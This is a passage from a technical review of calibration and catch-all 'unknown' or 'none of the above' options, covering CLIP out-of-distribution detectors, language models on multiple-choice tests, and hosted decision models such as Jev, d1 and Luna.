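If the "no" probabilities for the tree are 0.90 for "bird", 0.95 for "dog" and 0.97 for "cat", the unknown class gets a probability of 0.91. CLIPN rejects the image because this is higher than the 0.84 for "bird".

This rule compares the unknown probability with the original $p_i$, which sum to 1 without it. If the "no" probability for "bird" were 0.79, the unknown class would get 0.82, and CLIPN would label the tree a bird because the original probability for "bird", 0.84, is higher. But an unknown probability of 0.82 means that the image probably belongs to none of the listed classes.

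The "no" probabilities depend on the balance of matching and non-matching pairs in training. CLIPN's loss gives the two kinds of pair equal total weight, so its scores suit a setting where half the labels apply. With 1,000 labels and one correct answer, the log-odds that a label applies would need to fall by 6.9. SigLIP is trained with one match in tens of thousands of pairs, so its scores would be too low for the same 1,000 labels.

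CLIPN's average AUROC on the ImageNet test was 93.1%, between those of MCM and NegLabel. It did better than NegLabel on textures and on one of the two collections of scenes. The 2024 survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* notes that the extra training takes a lot of computation, but the trained model works in many domains without further examples.

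### Why a high AUROC does not establish calibration

The main results for MCM, NegLabel and CLIPN are AUROC and the share of unknown images accepted at a fixed threshold. Both depend only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes.

MCM is an extreme case because its AUROC is above 90% even though its score is badly calibrated as a probability. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 labels and a temperature of 1, the score cannot exceed 0.0073. Read as the probability that CLIP's label is correct, it would mean that CLIP is almost certainly wrong about every image, including the known images, most of which it labels correctly.

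Calibration also depends on how common unknown images are, and AUROC does not. Let $r(x)$ be the density of unknown images at $x$ divided by the density of known ones, and let $\pi$ be the share of unknown images in the traffic. Then

$$P(\text{known}\mid x)=\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi\,r(x)}$$

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that ranking images by $r(x)$ gives the best possible separation at any threshold, without needing a value for $\pi$. The correct probability for an image, however, does depend on $\pi$. Suppose half the test images are unknown and an image correctly gets a 0.9 probability of being known. If the same system later receives traffic that is 99% unknown, that image's probability should be 0.083, even though the AUROC would be the same in both settings.

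One of the two properties can improve while the other gets worse. In one experiment in *phepy* (2025), a set of simple visual tests for detectors of unusual inputs, reweighting the training examples greatly improved calibration but slightly lowered the area under the ROC curve.

Good separation also does not show where a classifier's predictions are poor. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well their uncertainty scores detected unknown images, and again by how well the scores identified inputs where the classifier did worse than the best possible predictor. The two rankings were very different, which makes sense because $r(x)$ contains no information about the classifier's errors.

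### Images with several known objects

When several labels are true of an image, a softmax splits the probability among them, so a threshold of 0.5 can reject a street scene full of known objects. NegLabel avoids this by summing the probabilities of the known labels, but its negative labels can also be true of the image. For example, if a photo of a bird in a forest has a similarity of 0.28 to the known label "bird" and 0.29 to the negative label "forest", and nothing else matches, its score is only 0.27.

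*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP also usually responds to only the most prominent object in such images. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, CLIP detected about one object category per image, although the true average is 2.9. The paper's adapted version detected 3.4.

For classifiers with a sigmoid for each label, Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, proposed adding up the evidence from all the labels. Their score, JointEnergy, is

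$$\sum_i\log(1+e^{z_i})=-\log\prod_i\bigl(1-\sigma(z_i)\bigr)$$

A low JointEnergy value suggests an unknown image. The right-hand side contains the same product that the hand-worked monitor used to estimate "no harm", so ranking images by JointEnergy is the same as ranking them by the probability that no label applies, calculated as if the labels were independent.

Suppose a street scene has three labels with logits of 2, and a portrait has one label with a logit of 2.5 and two at −6. The portrait has the higher maximum logit, but JointEnergy gives the street scene 6.4 and the portrait 2.6. On COCO and two other multi-label collections, JointEnergy separated known from unknown images better than scores based on the highest-scoring label alone.

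The sum also magnifies small errors, as the monitor's product did. With 80 labels, an image that scores 0.05 on every label has a JointEnergy of 4.1, while an image that scores 0.95 on one label and almost zero on the rest has a JointEnergy of 3.0. The image with no clear match is therefore rated as more familiar than the one with an obvious known object.

A photo can also show a known object next to an unlisted one. JointEnergy would probably accept a photo of a dog beside an unfamiliar machine, which is fine for organizing pet photos but not for a system that has to detect the machine. GL-MCM, an extension of MCM that *COOkeD* describes, addresses this by also comparing the labels with local features of the image. *NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detection, where the system has to assess individual objects. It uses a language model to propose the negative labels and keeps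 those least similar to the known classes.

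## "None of the above" in multiple-choice tests of language models

NegLabel builds its catch-all from thousands of specific words, whereas a multiple-choice test can use a single option, "none of the above". A language model reads this option together with the question and the other options, then answers with a letter. Its probabilities for the letters serve as label scores. Most studies use MMLU, a collection of 14,042 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

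### The calibration of one option

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated on ordinary MMLU questions, but a model can achieve this by comparing the options with each other. To test whether the models could judge each option on its own merits, the researchers replaced the last option, D, with "none of the above" in every question. The new option was correct wherever D had been the answer, about a quarter of the questions if the answers are evenly spread.

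Accuracy fell sharply. To see how the probabilities had changed, they drew a reliability diagram for option D alone, using its probability in every question, including those where the model chose another letter. If D's probability averages 0.10 in one bin but D is right 30% of the time, the model gives D 0.20 too little on average there, and gives A, B and C together 0.20 too much.

The calibration of D was much worse when it meant "none of the above" than when it was an ordinary answer. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and putting 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help. (If the bias were the same everywhere, a constant would repair it, as with the monitor's benign logit. Adding 1.35 to the logit of D raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.30.)

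The same models did better with independent scoring. Kadavath and colleagues showed them one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. These were 2022 models without training as chat assistants, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Choosing the least wrong option

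A model might miss "none of the above" because it doesn't know the subject. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, controlled for this by keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then asked a separate yes/no question about each option, and in another version replaced the correct option with "None of the above". These are the results on MMLU without examples in the prompt. The last column cubes the second to show how often a model would reject all three wrong options if its errors on them were independent.

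| Model | Accepts the correct option | Rejects a wrong option | Chooses "None of the above" when it is right | Would reject all three wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% | 17.2% | 14% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% | 32% |
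| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 43.6% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% | 39% |

LLaMA 3 70B always picked the correct answer when it was among the options, but accepted more than half of the wrong answers when given each one alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that models may pick the least incorrect option without classifying the others as wrong.

Six of the seven models chose "None of the above" more often than the last column would predict, so difficulty rejecting individual options could explain most of the failures without any special bias against that answer. This doesn't rule out such a bias, because a model's errors on the three options are probably correlated, which would make it reject all three more often than the cube would predict.

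### The option as answer and as distractor

In that test "None of the above" was always right, so a model that chose it every time would have scored 100%. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tested questions where it was wrong. They first excluded MMLU questions that would become ambiguous without their correct answer, such as one where removing the correct answer, "a fetus", makes "an embryo" a tempting substitute. They then made two versions of the remaining questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" in one and a randomly chosen wrong answer in the other.

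Across 28 models, average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" was the right answer and 67.4% when it was a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3, the best model when the option was right, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the option was wrong, a model that never chose it would have had one fewer wrong answer to choose from, so its accuracy should have risen. Instead the average fell by about six points, which suggests that models also sometimes chose the option when it was wrong.

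GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 48.7% when "None of the above" was the correct answer. In a related test that asked for an immediate answer, the average probability it assigned to its chosen letter fell by only 0.03, so the model was probably very overconfident on these questions.

Students also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which average exam scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Exam researchers disagree about whether the option tests knowledge well, because students can reach it by elimination without knowing the true answer. Tam and colleagues applied two measures from exam research to the language models. The first, the discrimination index, is the share of the strongest test-takers who answer a question correctly minus the share of the weakest who do. In science and technology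 subjects, it rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when "none of the above" was right. The second, reliability, measures how consistently the questions rank test-takers, and it stayed at 0.93 or higher. Earlier research on human exams had also found that the option did little harm to reliability.

Tam and colleagues then trained LLaMA 3 8B on all three kinds of question, using step-by-step answers the model had written itself. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the correct answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer them over incorrect ones. The baseline model had trained only on questions without a "none of the above" option.

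| Training | Original questions | Option is right | Option is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| DPO | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

DPO doubled accuracy to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but lowered it by more than nine points when that option was wrong. With these figures, DPO gives higher overall accuracy than the baseline only if "None of the above" is the answer to more than about 24% of the questions that include it. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, DPO raised accuracy from 18.2% to 38.9% when the option was right and lowered it from 39.0% to 30.0% when the option was wrong.

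### Reasoning models and the results of 2026

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answers in MMLU with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5, far below chance, and from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models trained to reason at length before answering lost much less accuracy, with o3-mini falling from 89% to 65% and DeepSeek-R1-70B from 72% to 60%.

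Some of these errors may come from the questions rather than the models. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same replacement in 100 medical exam questions, had a clinician check them, and kept only the 68 where the new option was clearly right. On these, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

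Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models on ten-option mathematics questions. They removed the correct option and told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct, so the catch-all appeared in the instructions rather than in the list of options. They also excluded questions with a second defensible answer. The last column covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs with the correct option present.

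| Model and questions | Accuracy with the correct option listed | Abstains once it is gone | Picks a wrong option on questions it reliably solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mathematics | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, mathematics | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, mathematics | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mathematics | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
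| GPT-5 mini, mixed MMLU subjects | 94.0% | 53.5% | 42.2% |

The failure is now much smaller in mathematics, but GPT-5 mini's result on mixed subjects is no better than GPT-4o's in 2024. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date.

When the prompt gave only the scoring rule (4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it reliably solved, compared with 9.1% under the explicit instruction. Part of that difference could be sensible guessing. By Chow's reasoning, answering raises the expected score under this rule whenever the chance of being right exceeds 20%, and the model can't tell from the rule alone that the chance is zero. The instruction "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN"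 worked no better, at 32.5%. Changing the penalty to −0.5 or −2 while keeping the explicit instruction made almost no difference.

Recent models seldom choose "none of the above" when it is wrong. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave models a profile of a speaker's beliefs and feelings and asked which continuation of a conversation fitted it. Across three kinds of dialogue, GPT-5 chose "none of the above" 62% to 87% of the time when it was right and at most 2% of the time when it was wrong. In the selection problems of *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), four models never chose this option when a solution existed. When no solution existed, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, the open-weight OSS-120B 56% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%.

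A model that correctly chooses "none of the above" may not understand why the other options fail. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions that lacked a necessary piece of information and checked the models' explanations as well as their answers. Several models chose "none of the above" correctly more than 85% of the time, but gave the right reason only 8% to 30% of the time.

### Why models miss the option

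Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from exams that "None of the above" is usually wrong. They did not test this, but it would explain scores below chance. Giving the option a low probability would also be calibrated in ordinary exams, where it is rarely right. DPO's effect fits this explanation, because the trained model chose the option more readily both when it was right and when it was wrong. Examples in the prompt give mixed evidence. When Wang and colleagues included example questions whose answer was "None of the above", ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU rose from 23.7% to 48.5%, but LLaMA 2 13B's fell from 17.2% to 6.7%.

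Less familiar wordings usually don't improve on "None of the above", which suggests that the phrase itself isn't the problem. Tam and colleagues tried four wordings on three models. "Answer not found" was the worst for all three, and LLaMA 8B scored 13% with it, compared with 32% for "None of the above". In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 chose "None of the above" in 32% of five-option maths problems where it was right, but "Something else" in only 17%. Removing the phrase didn't help either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and let the model reply "no answer", GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions, compared with the 69% it scored with "None of the above" and examples.

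Models do not avoid every catch-all answer, and some overuse "Unknown". In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to true/false questions made three models choose it 34.5% of the time and cut their accuracy by about 20 points, but adding it to multiple-choice questions changed little. "Unknown" is closer to a deferral than "none of the above" is, because a model can choose it without rejecting the other answers.

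The position of "None of the above" among the options explains little of why models fail to choose it. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about videos and placed "None of the above" in each of the four positions. The models still usually missed it and gave the wrong options far more probability.

The best-supported explanation is that a model has to reject every alternative, which seems to be harder when the alternatives are more plausible. The video models did worst on questions about time, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the missing answer. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports the same pattern in specialised decision models, which chose the catch-all in 93% to 100% of lists with random wrong options but in 7% to 37% of lists with a human-rights dataset's own wrong options. The number of alternatives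 seems to matter less. In Kim and Jung's tests, GPT-5 mini had to reject nine wrong options in mathematics and three in the mixed subjects, yet it did far better in mathematics. Tam and colleagues also found the smallest losses in mathematics, and they point out that a model can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed.

Training models to follow instructions may add to the problem. Wang, Lin and colleagues cite a finding by Góral and colleagues that such training makes models worse at noticing that no option is valid. It can't be the only cause, because the 2022 models underused "none of the above" without it.

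Prompting a model to check each option against the evidence helps. Such a prompt raised Qwen3-VL's rate of choosing "None of the above" on the video questions from 17.4% to 48.2%. However, the model's average response grew from 8 tokens to more than 1,000, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

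## Decision models: options added, removed or missing

A decision model takes an input, a question and the allowed answers from the user, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Checking every option in writing is too slow for software that makes thousands of small decisions an hour, such as which team should answer a support ticket.

TypeSafe AI released a decision model called Jev in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", but the company has not published the model's architecture. Liquid AI offers a similar model, d1, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna Decisions. In *Release*, Willison (2026) found OpenAI's interface very similar to Jev's, with the same three kinds of question: yes/no, a choice from a list, and a rating on an ordered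 scale.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a customer's complaint about a failed payout. Jev gave "billing" a probability of 0.97 when asked which of four teams should take the ticket, and gave "yes" a probability of 0.07 when asked separately whether the customer wanted a refund. The probabilities in a list question always sum to 1, as in a softmax, while a yes/no question gets its own probability, as with a sigmoid.

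The makers invite users to act on these probabilities. Munot's *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* quotes TypeSafe's documentation: "Higher probability should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct." Liquid AI promises "calibrated probabilities across a fixed set of outcomes", and OpenAI recommends thresholds for routing, filtering and review. Box, a document company and early customer, already sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

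### When exactly one option is correct

For ordinary lists, the claim holds up fairly well. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, tested Jev on 37 public datasets, including 22 where the task was to pick the one correct option from a list. Over all 279,925 answers on those 22 datasets, the top option's expected calibration error was 2.8 percentage points. Three large datasets supplied 63% of these answers, and weighting each dataset equally gives an average error of 6.1 points.

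Most of the error was overconfidence, which was worst where Jev was least accurate. On a dataset whose emotion labels came from hashtags, Jev was right 58.5% of the time and its calibration error was 27.9 points. Other kinds of model can also be well calibrated. Deußer and colleagues also scored Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, from its next-token probabilities. Its average error over 33 datasets was 7.5 points, compared with Jev's 7.4.

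Yes/no questions gave different results. With one question per input, Jev's probabilities were slightly low, averaging 0.465 when 51.8% of the answers were yes. With one question for each of many labels, such as 28 emotions, they were far too high, averaging 0.209 when only 4.1% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't use the fact that a text usually expresses only one or two of the 28 emotions.

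This bias would distort any estimate of the probability of "none of these" calculated from the yes/no answers. If eight independent labels each score 0.209, the product formula from the hand-worked monitor gives a 15% chance that none applies. If each label really applies 4.1% of the time, the correct figure is 72%.

Jev still ranked the inputs well for each label, so better thresholds recovered much of the loss. Fitting thresholds on 1,000 training examples raised Jev's F1 score for spotting unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75. The median fitted threshold for the emotions was 0.86.

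### Lists with no correct option

One of the 22 list datasets, CLINC150, contains requests to a virtual assistant. Deußer and colleagues listed its 150 kinds of request and added an "out of scope" option. Jev chose this option for 77.6% of the requests that fitted none of the 150, and 94.1% of its "out of scope" answers were correct.

Munot tested Jev, d1 and Luna on three harder tasks. In MetaTool, the model chooses software tools for a user's request. In HotpotQA, it chooses passages that support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, it chooses which of ten articles of the European Convention were violated, based on the facts of a human-rights case. Munot made lists with no correct option either by using random options from elsewhere in the dataset or by keeping only an example's own wrong options. The table shows the average top probability when the list had no "none of the above" option,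 and how often the models chose that option when Munot added it.

| Task and wrong options | Top probability without the catch-all: Jev | d1 | Luna | Chose the catch-all: Jev | d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, the example's own | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 84% | 88% | 79% |
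| ECtHR, the example's own | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Without a catch-all option, the models gave a wrong option an average probability of between 0.49 and 0.87. A uniform guess over ten options would give each 0.10. On ECtHR cases with exactly one violated article, the same models had calibration errors of 1 to 3 points. Their probabilities, like the three-label monitor's scores, are reliable only when at least one listed option applies.

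Adding the catch-all solved the problem when the wrong options were obviously irrelevant, but not in the legal cases. This fits the earlier multiple-choice tests, in which plausible alternatives made "none of the above" harder to choose. The legal result needs some caution, though, because there were only 153 such cases. Each also reached the court because someone alleged a violation, so to choose "none of the above", a model has to predict that the complaint failed, which is hard even without a bias against that option.

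Luna can also refuse a question and return no probabilities. It refused 46% of all the lists of random options, so its averages in the table leave out many lists. When Munot varied one refused request, Luna answered if the list included "none of the above" or a passage that fitted. Refusal may therefore serve partly as an unlisted catch-all, but Luna gives no reason when it refuses, and one request is little evidence. Jev and d1 never refused.

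### Several correct options sharing one unit of probability

A list can also contain more than one correct option. One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Answering it requires two of the ten passages, one with Rubin's date of birth and one with Sharapova's. Munot asked for every passage that supports the answer. Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07, d1 gave them 0.94 and 0.06, and Luna gave them 0.93 and 0.02.

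In a softmax, two correct options can't both score above 0.5. They could score 0.5 each, but even a moderate difference between their logits makes the split uneven. For example, logits of 5.0 and 2.4 would give sigmoid probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92, so both options would look correct, but a softmax over the two would give 0.93 and 0.07.

The split was similarly uneven in all three datasets. In lists with several correct options, the highest-scoring correct option scored 55 to 74 percentage points higher than the lowest, on average. The models still ranked every correct option above every wrong one in many lists, but 28% to 50% of those lists had a correct option that scored below the uniform share, usually 0.10.

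Munot also removed the top correct option and asked again. On MetaTool, Jev's average probability for the second correct tool rose from 0.11 to 0.71, so its low score mostly reflected competition from the first tool rather than uncertainty about whether the second was correct. Dividing the second option's original score by the probability left after removing the first predicts its new score fairly well. On the MetaTool lists where this calculation was reliable, it gave 0.77 and the actual average was 0.72. The prediction was less accurate on HotpotQA, where it gave 0.80 and the actual average was 0.67.

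Some of the unevenness could be reasonable, because one passage may be more useful than another. To rule this out, Munot gave the models lists of five identical copies of one correct option, distinguished only by random IDs. Each copy should get 0.20. Munot rotated the list so that every copy appeared once in every position.

| | Gap between different correct options: MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR | Gap between identical copies: MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR |
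|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 74 | 60 | 58 | 18 | 26 | 17 |
| d1 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 37 |
| Luna | 55 | 57 | 61 | 79 | 75 | 51 |

The gaps are in percentage points. Luna and d1 ranked the first copy highest in 76% to 98% of the lists. Jev's splits were more even, and the position it ranked highest most often varied by task. On ECtHR, it ranked the last copy highest 56% of the time.

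Position seems to matter most when the options' content doesn't determine which one to choose. Moving the single correct tool from first to tenth place in a MetaTool list changed accuracy by 2 points for Jev and 4 for d1, but lowered Luna's by 13. A test with one correct option can therefore miss a position effect that determines which of two correct options gets most of the probability.

### Thresholds and yes/no questions

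TypeSafe's documentation gives an example in which a threshold of 0.25 selects both correct options out of three. In Munot's lists of ten, the thresholds that most often selected exactly the right set were lower, between 0.02 and 0.08. Munot chose these thresholds on the test data, which favours the method, but they still selected the wrong set in 36% to 66% of the lists.

One alternative is to ask a separate yes/no question about each option. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the right set, again using that method's best threshold.

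| | MetaTool: list | MetaTool: yes/no | HotpotQA: list | HotpotQA: yes/no | ECtHR: list | ECtHR: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 57% | 31% | 62% | 29% | 52% | 44% |
| d1 | 46% | 38% | 64% | 27% | 48% | 54% |
| Luna | 34% | 24% | 49% | 27% | 54% | 38% |

Yes/no questions did better only for d1 on the legal cases. On HotpotQA, this may be partly because each yes/no question showed the model just one passage. Another HotpotQA question asks what government post was held by the woman who played a certain film role. The passage about her career looks relevant only to a reader who knows from another passage that she played the role, a connection that joint scoring can use.

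Jev's scores also depended on wording. For the tennis question, when asked "Does this passage support the answer?", Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.31 and Sharapova's 0.14. When asked whether the passage had information that answered part of the question, it gave them 0.63 and 0.52. The split in the list question stayed uneven under both wordings.

The calibration error of the yes/no answers was 3 to 9 points overall, but easy negatives lowered this average. About half to three quarters of the answers were below 0.1, and nearly all of those were for wrong options. Without these low answers, the error was 8 to 18 points.

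### Do the answers agree with each other?

Probabilities from different kinds of question should be consistent with each other. Li, He and Li tested this in *Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (2026), using 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each text, they asked Jev whether each label applied, whether each label did not apply, and which of the three applied.

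The probabilities given for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1. Their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the variation between repeated requests. The error was 0.142 when the first answer was uncertain (between 0.3 and 0.7) and 0.018 when it was close to 0 or 1. Qwen3.8-27B had larger errors, 0.293 when Li, He and Li read its probabilities from its first token and 0.122 when they asked it to write them out.

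The three yes/no probabilities should also sum to 1, because one label was always correct. Jev's summed to 1.14 on average, which would give "none of the three" a probability of −0.14. Rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 didn't make them agree with the list probabilities. A label's two probabilities differed by 0.091 on average before Li, He and Li rescaled, and by 0.096 after.

TypeSafe describes a list answer as relative to the listed options and a yes/no answer as absolute. It warns that answers to separate questions may be inconsistent and that users shouldn't apply a threshold from one kind of question to the other. The over-prediction in both studies suggests that yes/no answers shouldn't be assumed to be calibrated, even if they are absolute in this sense.

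### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Even if the probabilities in a list depend on which options it contains, the ratio between two of them could stay the same when another option is added. If "refund" is four times as probable as "exchange", it would still be four times as probable after "weather forecast" is added. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The hand-worked monitor had this property as long as its logits stayed fixed, but a model that reads the options together may not.

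Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev with almost 300,000 calls. Their texts were banking questions (BANKING77), requests to an assistant (CLINC150) and news stories. For each text, $A$ was the correct label and $B$ the strongest wrong one. They measured the log-odds

$$L=\ln\frac{P(A)+0.005}{P(B)+0.005}$$

with $A$ and $B$ alone on the list, and again with a third option, $C$. (Jev rounds to two decimals, and the 0.005 avoids division by zero.) They averaged over different orders of the options, so that a preference for one position would cancel. The analysis covers 647 contested texts, about a quarter of the total, in which $A$ and $B$ had both received at least 0.05. For clearer texts, they did not estimate the shift.

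Jev's answers vary a little even when the request is identical, so the measured shift $\Delta L$ would rarely be zero even if $C$ had no effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every list twice and calculated the squared excess

$$y=(\Delta L)^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2}$$

where $n_3$ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option list and $n_2$ is the same for the two-option list. Suppose the random errors in $L$ have variances $\sigma_3^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. On average, $(\Delta L)^2$ is then the square of the true shift plus $\sigma_3^2+\sigma_2^2$. A difference between two runs contains two errors, so $n_3^2$ averages $2\sigma_3^2$ and $n_2^2$ averages $2\sigma_2^2$. Half their sum cancels the noise exactly, and $y$ averages the square of the true shift. Its square root, after averaging over the texts, gives the typical size of the shift regardless of direction.

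### One added option

| Added option | Its probability | Typical shift, BANKING77 | Typical shift, CLINC150 | Average shift toward the correct label | Top choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
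| Label similar to the wrong one | 1.3% | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 10.4% | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

The second and last columns are for BANKING77, and the last covers all its texts, including the clear ones. For comparison, repeating an identical request changed the top choice about 1% of the time.

All ten shifts were larger than noise could explain. Even an unrelated topic that received only a thousandth of the probability changed the odds between the other two options, so it must have changed their scores. Rajput and colleagues infer from Jev's behaviour that it probably reads the whole option list together. The effect remained when they replaced each option's name with a placeholder such as "Option 37" and moved the real name into a description.

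A shift of 0.3 in log-odds has little effect on a system that only takes the top answer. It has more effect on one that uses thresholds, because it can move a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76.

The paraphrase tests what happens when an option appears twice. If the paraphrase counted as a new option in the softmax, as strong as $B$, then $A$ would lose probability only because the list contained two versions of $B$. Under elimination by aspects, another theory of choice, the two versions would share $B$'s old probability and $A$'s would not change.

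| | Correct label | Wrong label | Its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | not listed |
| Predicted with fixed logits | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev came close to the second prediction for the correct label, but split the rest unevenly. This is good for accuracy, since a duplicate of a wrong answer barely hurts the right one, but less good for an alarm on a single label. If a monitor lists both "violence" and "physical threats", the two may divide the probability so that neither reaches the alarm threshold.

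### Lists of up to 255 options

Rajput and colleagues then lengthened the lists to 255 options, the most that Jev accepts. They added either unrelated labels or other labels from the same dataset, until those ran out.

| Options on the list | Typical shift: unrelated labels | Typical shift: related labels | Accuracy: unrelated | Accuracy: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
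| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift kept growing with each doubling of the list. At 255 options it was about 1, enough to turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86. The 253 unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability, so they changed the odds far more than their own scores would suggest. On average, long lists of unrelated labels also moved the odds towards the wrong label.

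Accuracy hardly reflects these shifts. It was slightly higher with 64 related options than with four, although the typical shift had more than doubled. Munot cites a study by Li and Chen which found that renormalising Jev's original probabilities predicts its overall accuracy after some options are removed. That is compatible with the shifts here, because changes in opposite directions on different texts can leave the number of correct answers almost the same.

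### Separate questions and two baselines

Options affected each other only when they were on the same list. When Rajput and colleagues put up to 128 other questions in the same request, the average probability of $A$ changed by less than 0.001. Asking a separate yes/no question for each option therefore removes the dependence on the list. With separate questions, adding options typically changed the ratio between two yes-probabilities by 0.02 or less.

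Choosing the option with the highest yes-probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than asking the list question. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the list question. Yes/no scores can be compared across different lists, but they still need calibrating.

Rajput and colleagues ran two small open models for comparison. Kev-4B scores each option independently and then normalises the scores. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is given all the options in its prompt and scores each one by the probability it assigns to the option's name. These accuracies are for contested texts only, so they are lower than the ones above.

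| | Typical shift from one added option | Accuracy with 2 options | With 255, unrelated | With 255, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% | 51.0% |

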